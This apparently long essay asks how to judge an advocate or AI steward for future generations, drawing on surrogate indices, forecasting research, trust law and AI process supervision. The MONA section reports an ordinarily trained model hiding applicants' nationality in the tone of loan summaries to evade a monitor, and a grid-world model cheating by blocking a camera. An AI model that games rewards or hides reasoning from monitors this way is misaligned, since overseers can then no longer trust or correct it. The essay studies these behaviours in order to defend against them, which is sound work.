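Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions because the full results exist. At six quarters, surrogacy held up well, but comparability did not. Employment ended up about 1.1 points lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early records and backgrounds, a gap too large to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other places put more effort into training.

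The index may have remained accurate despite this error because it compares two groups within Riverside. If everyone in Riverside does 1.1 points worse than predicted, the error is the same in both groups and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. An error that affected the treated group more would not have fully cancelled out.

Without these assumptions, the data are consistent with a much wider range of effects. If Athey and colleagues drop surrogacy, the true effect could lie anywhere between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. If they keep surrogacy and drop comparability, the range runs from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. A verifier who used the figure of 6.1 would be relying on the assumptions as much as on the records.

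Companies can test the method more often because their long-term results arrive sooner. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares the index with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no effect" would have been right in the roughly 79% of tests that showed no significant effect after two months. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% also passed the two-month test. The index missed 35% of the changes that passed.

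### A forecast of +6 and a truth of −4

Suppose a government pays farmers to dig wells and irrigate more land. Its indicator is farm output, which rises by 3 points. In older data from other regions, each extra point was associated with a gain of 2 in welfare fifty years later, so the forecast effect is 3 × 2, or +6. But the wells also drain the groundwater, which nobody measures, and the loss reduces later welfare by 10. The true effect is 6 − 10, or −4. An advocate who recommended the wells would be rated well on the forecast, even though the wells made later generations worse off.

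With ten times as many farms in the trial, statisticians could estimate the +6 more precisely, but they would still miss the harm.

Measuring the groundwater would help if the older data include places where it fell. Suppose each metre of fall was associated with a loss of 2, and the new wells lower the water by 5 metres. Including that loss of 10 would bring the index to −4. But if the water never fell much in any of the older regions, nobody can estimate the loss per metre.

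A careful statistician could report a range instead. If she assumes that everything she didn't measure adds or subtracts at most 10, the true effect lies between −4 and +16, so the ministry still can't tell whether to pay for the wells. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that, without surrogacy, the data are consistent with an effect of any size if the outcome can take any value. They could give limits for Riverside only because the outcome was whether a person had a job, which has just two possible values.

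The forecast can have the wrong sign even when the policy has no side effects. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause of both the early and the late results makes the index overestimate the true effect. In the older data, for example, the farms with high output may have belonged to skilled farmers who also looked after their soil. A subsidy can give an unskilled farmer the same output without making him more skilled. In the worst case, the early measurement improves while the late outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for hidden causes of this kind, but it still requires older data.

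### Why the older data rarely exist for a century

To build an index for 2120, researchers would need many places where somebody took the right measurements about a century ago and we know how people live now. Athey and colleagues had almost 14,000 people and needed only nine years of records. The Wales Centre for Public Policy (WCPP) dates the first Welsh set of 46 indicators to March 2016, so nobody can compare them with life a century later until 2116.

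Wales would still be a single case in 2116. An ordinary regression needs more cases than measurements, so using all 50 current indicators would require well over 50 countries with similar records. Few countries are likely to keep the same list for a hundred years. Wales went from 46 indicators to 50 within six years, and the Welsh Government first reported on the new justice indicator in 2025, four years after adding it.

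Comparability is also much harder to believe over a century. In 1920s Wales, more mining jobs might have looked like a sign of lasting prosperity, but nearly all the mines have since closed. An index built on data from that period could work well for the 20th century but poorly for the 21st.

Physical processes are a partial exception. Some dams are about a hundred years old, so engineers can check whether the storage a reservoir lost in its first ten years predicted how much it lost over its first hundred, at least where the river stayed much the same. Silt will also settle in 2120 the same way it did in 1926. Nobody has comparable evidence on how today's mental well-being affects people four generations later.

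Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have already matched long-term results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* tests the method on data from nine randomised trials. Such a library would be valuable for judging policies with effects over ten or twenty years. But researchers can add an index only after the long-term results are known, so the library will be slow to cover the longer periods that matter most to an advocate for future generations.

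### Paying the advocate for the indicator

If a parliament uses a short-term indicator to decide an advocate's budget or reappointment, the advocate has a reason to improve the number by whatever means is easiest.

Suppose a reservoir loses 1% of its original storage to silt each year. Low outlets would halve the loss, leaving 95% of the storage in year 10 and 50% in year 100. If the parliament rewards the advocate for the storage that surveyors measure in year 10, the advocate could skip the outlets and have the reservoir dredged in year 9, which recovers 6% of the original volume. The surveyors would then measure 96%, slightly more than with the outlets. But silt would keep building up at the original rate, and only 6% of the storage would remain by year 100.

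In older data, a reservoir's storage in year 10 could have predicted its storage in year 100 very well, because nobody had dredged a reservoir to improve its survey results. Once people are rewarded for storage in year 10, they change their behaviour and the old relationship no longer holds. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait: if a company learned from informative advertisements that clicks lead to purchases, it will overrate an advertisement that only tricks people into clicking. They also mention teachers who drill pupils for a particular test.

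A business experiment shows that the choice of target matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared different ways of setting a company's policy towards its customers. A policy that aimed directly at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy. A surrogate index was a better target because it weights early measurements by what they predict about revenue after 18 months. The researchers could confirm this because they had the actual revenue figures 18 months later.

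Using several indicators makes cheating harder. Athey and colleagues recommend combining clicks with time spent on the website, since clickbait raises clicks more easily than time spent. For the reservoir, surveyors could also measure how much silt arrives and leaves each year, so that dredging would no longer look like a solution. The verifier could also keep some measurements secret, but each of these fixes works only against tricks that somebody has thought of.

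The problem grows with the number of plans an advocate can compare. Suppose ten plans are all worthless, and the indicator scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 8 points. With 1,000 worthless plans, it will appear to be worth about 16. A human office might compare ten plans in a year, while an AI steward could compare 1,000 in an afternoon and recommend the one the indicator overrates most, without any intention to deceive.

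### Forecasts that experts made 25 years ago

Unlike a fixed formula, a forecaster who is asked about storage in year 100 can take the dredging into account. But it is hard to find out whether people are any good at such forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. Old forecasts could be scored instead, but many are too vague. Open Philanthropy also notes that, for others, nobody reliably measures what was forecast any more.

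The best evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them after the last 25-year period ended in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

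Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
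| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The specialists were clearly better at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did become nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, although both groups did better than someone who always predicted no change.

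This is evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead. But the result on nuclear weapons depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues stress that they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and that the period was calm. They also mention the small samples and a scale that jumped from 0 to 10%. On the other hand, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more time.

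Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend to 100 years by fitting a curve to the scores. On this projection, specialists on nuclear weapons would still easily beat someone who always answers 50%, while forecasts about borders would be no better than that soon after year 50. The curve is based on three points in time, and always answering 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Someone who always predicted no change on nuclear weapons scored 0.12 after 25 years, where lower is better, less than half the 0.25 scored by always answering 50%.

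Advocates for future generations often warn of rare disasters, and such warnings are especially hard to score. In 1997 the specialists gave nuclear war within ten years an average probability of 5%, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Had there been one by 2007, they would have scored worse, with an average of 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). The less worried group looks better until the disaster happens, so a parliament that rewarded its advocate for such scores would in most decades favour whoever worried least, even if the danger was real.

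The forecasts were also about what would happen, rather than what a policy would change. To judge the advice on the outlets, a verifier needs a forecast of the storage with them and one without, but can check only the one for the choice that was made.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters when nobody can check the outcome in time, or at all. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and keeps them apart. Each forecaster estimates the answer but earns a reward for coming close to the other group's typical estimate, such as its median.

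For the reservoir, both groups might estimate how much storage will remain in 2120 with the outlets and without them. If the first group's median is 48% with the outlets and 5% without, a member of the second group who answered 50% and 4% would score well. The groups can finish in a month, and the organiser can score both estimates, including the one for the option that is not chosen.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. The idea is that forecasters who can't talk to the other group have little to go on except the evidence, so if they expect that group to study it carefully, their best guess is whatever a careful study would find. Karger and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers later became known, and forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those rewarded based on the real outcome. The researchers also had skilled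 forecasters use the method to estimate how different policies would affect Covid-19 deaths, where nobody could observe what each policy would have done.

The experiment on checkable questions is encouraging, but it covered short periods. It can't show that the groups would be right about 2120, because the method rewards agreement. Suppose both groups assume that rainfall will stay the same, and they estimate the remaining storage at 48% and 47%. If heavier storms wash down more silt and only 15% remains, both groups will still have earned nearly full marks.

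The rule can also discourage people from using what only they know. For example, a forecaster might walk the valley and see that a hillside is about to collapse into the river. She thinks 20% of the storage will remain, but expects the other group to say 48% because they haven't seen the hillside. To earn the reward, she has to answer 48%. The organiser can reduce this problem by letting everyone submit evidence for both groups to read before they answer.

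The choice of who counts as skilled can also determine the answer. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. The specialists were more pessimistic about threats to humanity, especially long-run threats from AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much. A forecaster rewarded for matching the specialists would have had reason to give a gloomier answer than one rewarded for matching the superforecasters.

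If verifiers used two AI systems as the two groups, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between an engineer and a farmer who had studied the river separately. Systems from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many of the same errors. Verifiers might be tempted to use them anyway, since they are cheap and can run continuously.

### AI forecasters and the test of consistency

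An AI steward would probably make its own forecasts, and researchers have begun to measure how accurate such forecasts are. In 2024, Karger and others launched ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have read the answers. On a sample of 200 questions, expert human forecasters did significantly better than the best language model of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that ranking may no longer hold.

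A verifier who can't wait for the outcome can still check whether a system's probabilities are consistent. The chance that a dam fails and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. The chance that it fails by 2100 can't be lower than the chance that it fails by 2050. Suppose a system gives 60% to "the dam will fail" and 60% to "the dam will not fail". Someone betting on those probabilities should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the dam fails, and another 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost £1.20 and return £1 whatever happened.

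Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used checks of this kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models With Consistency Checks* and found, for example, that GPT-4 predicted sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible for a record. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Systems with more consistent probabilities tended to have better Brier scores once the answers were known.

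That makes consistency useful as an early warning. A verifier could ask an AI steward the same question in a hundred forms and find contradictions within the hour, without knowing what will happen by 2120. This check is especially helpful for risks that accumulate. As Tetlock and colleagues explain, a steady risk of 1% a year comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. A steward that estimated the risk at 1% for next year and 5% for the century would have to explain why it expected the annual risk to fall soon.

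But a system can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. A steward that is certain no dam will ever fail has probabilities that add up, and so does one that expects every dam to fail tomorrow. Developers can also train a system to pass the checks, which would remove its contradictions but might not make its forecasts any more accurate.

A good record over months doesn't show that a system can forecast decades ahead. A forecaster can do well on next month's river levels by assuming that most things stay as they are, but levels a century from now depend more on new technology, migration and politics. A thousand correct forecasts about 2026 also test the system only under that year's conditions. Evaluators can use past decisions to test a system over longer periods, though its training data may already include the outcomes.

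The nuclear forecasts show that a short record can mislead. After five years, the specialists had done no better than someone who always predicted no change, and the other forecasters had done slightly worse. A verifier who stopped there would have concluded that neither group had any skill, but after 25 years both groups were well ahead of that baseline. An AI steward could show the opposite pattern, with an excellent first year followed by poor long-term results.

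A system that starts forecasting in 2026 won't have its first 25-year scores until 2051. Until then, a verifier can learn most from questions where early and late results depend on the same process. If the steward predicts that the outlets will halve the loss of storage, and surveyors find after ten years that they haven't, the steward has misjudged the river, and there may still be time to change the plan.

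## Legal practice and experiments on judging conduct rather than results

Forecasts and early surveys judge an advocate by what its advice will probably achieve. A verifier can also judge how the advocate works rather than its results, as courts do with trustees, who manage property for other people. Many trustees work for people who have not been born. A man might leave his savings in trust so that his widow has the income for life and his grandchildren share the capital after her death. Some grandchildren may be born twenty years after he dies. By the time they can read the accounts, the trustees who made the important decisions may have retired.

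### What trustees owe to later beneficiaries

A trustee's first duty is loyalty, which means managing the property for the beneficiaries rather than for itself or a cause it favours. In Cowan v Scargill (1984), the miners' trustees of a coal industry pension scheme refused to let the scheme invest abroad, and the other trustees asked the court for directions. The judge held that the trustees had to put the beneficiaries' interests first, whatever they thought about foreign investment.

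Loyalty doesn't settle what to do when beneficiaries want different things. The widow would like bonds that pay a high income, even if inflation slowly erodes their value, while the grandchildren would do better from shares that pay little now but grow. The trustee must therefore be impartial between them, or keep an "even hand". *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, warns that this duty is easier to talk about than to give "practical bite" when one side complains about the investments.

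A trustee's duty of impartiality matters most when the later beneficiaries can't speak. CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter of an American casebook, includes a case in which a trustee could sell some tax-exempt investments at a price that would increase the trust's capital. The people receiving the income and those already certain to inherit objected, but others who might inherit were infants. The court held that the trustee had to consider the infants' interests and was right to ask a judge, even though all the adults it had consulted opposed the sale. An advocate for future generations who faces the same opposition usually can't ask a judge to decide.

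The third duty is prudence. In *In re Whiteley*, an English case from 1886, Lord Justice Lindley asked what care an ordinary prudent man would take when investing "for the benefit of other people for whom he felt morally bound to provide". American law has developed this into the prudent investor rule, under which courts assess the whole portfolio rather than each investment separately. They must judge a decision by what was known when the trustee made it, without using hindsight. Putting everything into a single risky company is therefore imprudent even if the shares go up. If a trustee put 2% of a fund into a bank that looked sound, the bank's later failure doesn't put the trustee at fault.

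The rule against hindsight protects trustees from blame for bad luck. It also makes prudence a test of how a trustee reached a decision, and a verifier could in principle apply that test to an advocate on the day the advocate decides.

### Sixty-four years at the bank

*Nestle v National Westminster Bank* shows how lenient the standard can be. William Nestle died in 1922 and left a trust fund of about £50,000. His granddaughter Georgina could not claim the capital until 1986, when her father, the last person entitled to the income, died. She received £269,203. She complained that the fund would have been worth about £1 million if it had kept up with retail prices, so on her figures it had lost nearly three quarters of its real value.

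*English fiduciary standards and trust* says that National Westminster Bank misunderstood its powers throughout, believing it could invest much less freely than the will allowed. The bank still won in the Court of Appeal in 1992, where one judge called the standard of prudence "undemanding", even for a bank. Clarke, who runs a financial reporting company, attributes the result to the bank's ability to show that it had not acted unreasonably at any stage, although the court also mentioned its "incompetence". PastPaperHero's student guide, *Nestle v National Westminster Bank Plc*, says the main issue was whether the bank had acted reasonably and honestly, rather than whether its decisions had produced the best results.

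An honest but mediocre trustee can therefore pass. That may be reasonable, since it spares trustees from impossible standards, but Georgina Nestle bore the consequences.

Even this undemanding test relies on evidence that a verifier of a national advocate would not have. The court could read in the will what the bank was supposed to do and for whom. It could measure the fund in pounds, compare it with a share index and ask how other trustees invested at the time. It also had a claimant who had come into her inheritance and could complain. An advocate that tells a ministry to build sediment outlets manages no fund, and its mandate may be only to protect future interests. A verifier could call the advice reasonable or unreasonable, but would have few similar decisions to compare it with.

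Parts of trust law would transfer more easily. *Prudence test for trustees in pension scheme investment* (2021) explains that, before prudence is considered, trustees must stay within the powers in the trust document and obtain any consent it requires. A parliament could set equally definite limits for an AI steward, such as a ban on contacting a contractor or changing its own instructions, and auditors could check the system's logs for breaches. The law firm Mills & Reeve also advises trustees to record their decisions, because a challenge may come years later, when they have forgotten their reasons.

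### The five Welsh ways of working

Welsh public bodies must apply five ways of working, a process standard written specifically for the long term. A council planning the reservoir might show it had applied them as follows.

| Way of working | What the public body must consider | What might be in the reservoir file |
|---|---|---|
| Long term | Balancing present needs against the ability to meet later ones | A projection of storage to 2120 |
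| Prevention | Stopping problems from starting or getting worse | A costed design with sediment outlets |
| Integration | How its objectives affect the national goals and other bodies' objectives | An assessment of the effect on farming and wildlife |
| Collaboration | Working with others who could help | Minutes of meetings with the water company |
| Involvement | Involving a diverse range of people with an interest | Responses from villagers and young people |

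Along with the report of her review of the Welsh Government, Future Generations Commissioner Howe's office published a "maturity matrix" and a "Ways of Working Progress Checker". Her *Section 20 Review* calls internal processes "machinery behind the scenes" and treats them as essential to applying the Act.

But all five items could be in the file without having influenced the design. Officials might choose the cheapest dam in March, as they always have, and write the section on future generations in May. The Caerphilly Observer reports that Mick Antoniw, a Labour politician who had helped to scrutinise the original bill, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) describes bodies that document long-term thinking but still put short-term budget pressures first. Writing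 the paperwork after the decision would explain this failure.

An auditor can make this harder by asking for dated drafts. If the design changed after the projection to 2120, the projection may have influenced it. If no consultation changed the plan, either the plan was unusually good or the planners ignored what they heard. An auditor who compared drafts from fifty projects could see how often the five ways had changed anything.

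### Experiments on people who answer for method or for results

A process standard may also change how well people think. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for process with accountability for results, using tasks in which people judged others' attitudes. They pointed out that holding someone accountable for results gives them an incentive but no guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite their work as evidence that accountability can, under some conditions, improve calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.

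The advantage of holding people accountable for their method rather than their results seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which accountability for method consistently improved judgement in fairly simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately. It gave no advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Advice on a reservoir looks more like the second kind, since losing 1% of the storage a year matters much more if the country has no other suitable valley. Another paper reports no effect on accuracy or strategy in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

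A much longer experiment took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in 2014 and 2015. Over ten months, the 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June. Forecasters in the three main groups were randomly assigned and took the same training. The organisers judged one group only on accuracy, another only on method, and the third equally on both.

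Half of the method score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained raters, who read the forecasters' written justifications without seeing their probabilities.

The organisers averaged the forecasts in each group and calculated a Brier score, this time on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on method scored 0.33, and the group judged on both scored 0.30. The gap between the accuracy and method groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small, but it widened over the season. For individual forecasters the difference was less clear, and on one of the two measures it disappeared. Forecasters who were not held accountable for either accuracy or method scored a much worse 0.41, but the comparison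 is weaker because they were not randomly assigned to that group.

The experiment counts against process standards, but less directly than it seems, because people judged on accuracy received a new score about three times a month and could learn from it, whereas an advocate for people in 2120 has almost no results to learn from. It is more worrying that the process rules did worse even though the organisers had chosen them using three years of data on what worked, since nobody has such data for advice about the next century.

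The raters also changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of the justifications from the group judged on method, compared with 8.2% from the group judged on accuracy. These changes improved the raters' forecasts by about the same amount in both cases. Judging people on method had made their justifications more persuasive but no more useful, which should concern any auditor who relies on written files.

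The wider evidence is mixed. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on highly unpredictable or politically charged tasks, and sometimes worsened it. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes how people can err when conditions are changing, either by following the rules too closely or by straying too far from them. An advocate judged only by its file is probably more likely to follow the rules too closely.

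A verifier can judge an advocate on both process and outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter, says that most real systems mix the two. In the tournament, individuals judged on both were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone. A parliament could judge an advocate mostly on method and add a few forecasts that can be checked within its term, such as how much silt will settle in the next three years.

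### Rewarding AI systems for approved steps

Developers of AI systems face the same choice when they train a model to solve problems in several steps. They can reward the model if its final answer is right, which is called outcome supervision, or have a person or another model score each step, which is called process supervision.

The first large comparisons used school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% for a model trained on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate worked solutions. But among problems answered correctly, the best model trained directly on final answers made reasoning errors in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model. These figures are rough. The 12.4% would have been 2.1%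 if an error had counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater had been enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps and used them to train a model to choose the best of many attempted solutions. The model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of difficult problems, well above the rate for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct.

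These experiments are now dated because they used models far weaker than current ones. They also depended on two things that an advocate for future generations lacks. People could tell whether a line of algebra was correct, and an answer key showed that approving good steps led to good answers. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the method will work in fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut.

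*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains why the answer key matters. It gives a condition for when rewarding steps leads to the best outcome. Roughly, the actions that earn the most total reward for their steps over the whole task must also be the actions with the best results. Suppose a steward earns 8 points for a plan with many consultations and 6 for a plan with sediment outlets, but the outlets would serve people in 2120 better. Training on those points would teach the steward to recommend the wrong plan. Someone would have to know which plan is better to discover that the points are in the wrong order.

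Researchers disagree about how well a model can learn from results alone. Emadi (2026) argues in *The Critical Horizon* that the information a final result contains about a step shrinks exponentially the earlier the step was taken. Beyond a certain distance, telling whether the step was good takes an impractical number of results, and somebody has to inspect the work in between. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that learning from results need not be much harder than learning from judged steps, provided that the data cover the relevant situations well enough. Emadi replies that in long processes of the kind he studies, the coverage required also grows exponentially. Both arguments assume that some final results are available. The reservoir has none yet, so a verifier has to inspect the steps whichever side is right.

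Emadi also warns auditors who add up points that small chances of error build up over many steps, just as a small yearly risk does over a century. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be correct, the average score is 99, but all of them are correct only about 37% of the time. An advocate's file could meet 99 requirements and still rest on a wrong estimate of the silt.

Judging steps can also make the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school mathematics. It gave the right answer 63.7% of the time when they rewarded correct steps, and 53.8% when they rewarded correct answers. According to the abstract, rewarding steps also produced more valid reasoning, but the paper's results show the reverse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of solutions were logically sound when steps were rewarded, compared with 40% when answers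 were. One likely reason is that every matching calculation earned credit, so the model wrote long solutions that contradicted themselves. A reward weighted 90% to steps and 10% to answers produced the highest share of sound solutions, 60%, with little loss of accuracy. The sample is small, but the problem resembles that of a council that adds an appendix for each of the five ways of working.

Another AI model often judges the steps, which is cheaper but less reliable. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to find faulty steps in mathematics from only 3,200 solutions, each marked right or wrong as a whole rather than step by step. But this training still depended on knowing which solutions were right, and nobody can yet know that about advice for 2120. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that AI judges can be biased and that models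 can learn to exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Training a steward without hindsight

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a training method that resembles the trustee's rule against hindsight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training, a model learns to choose the action that maximises

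r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, the later terms are rewards it can expect afterwards, and γ sets how much those count. A model trained this way may learn to prepare a trick now that pays off ten steps later. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single approval score A, so the model maximises r₀ + A. An overseer sets A by judging how useful the action looks for the future, before seeing what it leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

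In one test, a model summarised each loan application and then used the summary to approve or reject the loan. The researchers had rigged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the decision counted as correct, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model with ordinary training stopped mentioning nationality but learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

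The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version, the researchers had an unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval score. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Ignoring results would usually be a drawback, but a steward's overseers can't see the results for 2120 anyway.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA keeps a model from learning excellent strategies as well as harmful ones when its overseer can't understand them. They mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA, they say, would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. A steward trained with MONA might never propose a better way of managing silt if its overseers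 found the idea strange. It could still learn to flatter them, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

The approval also has to be good. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a small grid world from the original MONA research, in which a model should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With ordinary training, the model cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run with this overseer, the model still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

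That drop may be due more to how the experiment was run than to imperfect overseers. Heath trained the models for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. A model that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues had found that even quite inaccurate approval could work in the same grid world if the model could look a few steps further ahead.

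### How much a passed audit proves

Suppose that 10% of stewards are disloyal, meaning that they serve someone other than their beneficiaries. An audit of their working methods passes 95% of the loyal stewards and 70% of the disloyal ones, because disloyal stewards can also commission studies and hold consultations. Out of 1,000 stewards, 855 loyal and 70 disloyal ones pass. The audit therefore lowers the chance that a steward is disloyal only from 10% to 7.6% (70 in 925) for those who pass.

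Failing is more informative. The audit fails 45 loyal and 30 disloyal stewards, so 40% of those who fail are disloyal. That is a good reason to investigate them, but not to dismiss them without further evidence.

The value of a pass depends on the ratio between the pass rates of disloyal and loyal stewards, here 70% and 95%. Before the audit, the odds of disloyalty are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by 70/95, or about 0.74, which leaves a 7.6% chance of disloyalty. If all loyal stewards passed, that chance would fall only to 7.2%. If the pass rate for disloyal stewards were cut to 20% instead, it would fall to 2.3%.

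Repeating the same audit may not help, because a disloyal steward that has learned to produce good paperwork will probably pass every time. If the same 70 disloyal stewards always pass, while loyal stewards occasionally fail through bad luck, the chance of disloyalty after a second pass is 7.9%, slightly higher than after the first. If the audits were independent, five passes in a row would bring that chance down to 2.4%.

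The loan experiment suggests a better audit. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing wrong with either model, so it could not show which one was biased. The researchers found the bias by changing only the nationality in each application and scoring the model's decisions again. A verifier could give an AI steward two versions of the same reservoir project that differ only in whether the steward's owner would profit, and hide them among its ordinary work. This would be hard to do with a human commissioner, who would remember the first version, but an AI system can start each case with no memory of the other.

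The 10%, 95% and 70% are invented, and a real verifier would need to estimate them. Auditors could estimate the pass rate for disloyal stewards by secretly commissioning biased advice with convincing supporting files and counting how many passed, but this would cover only the kinds of disloyalty the auditors had thought of. The Nestle family's bank would have passed even a perfect test of loyalty, because it served no one else's interests, yet it misread its own powers for decades.

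## Evidence on judging an advocate by its stated reasons

An auditor may find every required document in a reservoir file and still not know why the ministry chose its design. A duty to give reasons makes the ministry, or the advocate advising it, write that down. For example, an advocate might advise against sediment outlets because it expects a new dam upstream to catch most of the silt. Once it publishes this premise, an engineer can object that the upstream dam has no funding. If the ministry follows the advice anyway, a verifier in 2050 can see from the published argument that it depended on a dam that was never built.

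Without the written record, a verifier in 2050 would know only that the advocate had opposed the outlets, and couldn't tell a reasonable bet from a careless one. But a vague reason is almost as useless as none, because critics couldn't test a statement that said only that outlets were "not appropriate at this time".

### What companies write when they have to explain

For decades, large British companies have worked under a "comply or explain" code, which lets them depart from rules about how their boards should work if they tell shareholders why, much as Welsh public bodies can reject recommendations after a section 20 review. The idea is that a sensible exception is better than following a rule that doesn't suit the company, and that shareholders will notice a bad excuse.

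Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined how 245 companies outside the financial sector applied eight provisions of such a code between 1998 and 2004. Under one provision, for example, directors' contracts should have a notice period of a year or less. The companies complied in 8,712 of 10,288 cases. In the other 1,576, they were supposed to explain why to shareholders, but in 17% of those cases they gave no explanation.

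Most of the explanations companies did give were uninformative. For most provisions, only about 20% of departures came with a verifiable reason specific to the company. The share was 14% for the rule on nomination committees and more than 40% for the rule on appointing a senior independent director. In one of the better explanations, GlaxoSmithKline argued in 2002 that longer contracts for its directors helped protect its intellectual property. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present".

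Even these figures overstate the quality of the explanations, because Faure-Grimaud and colleagues counted an explanation as good if it was specific, whether or not it made business sense. Where Arcot and Bruno could check the companies' factual claims, they found some were wrong. Companies also tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they complied.

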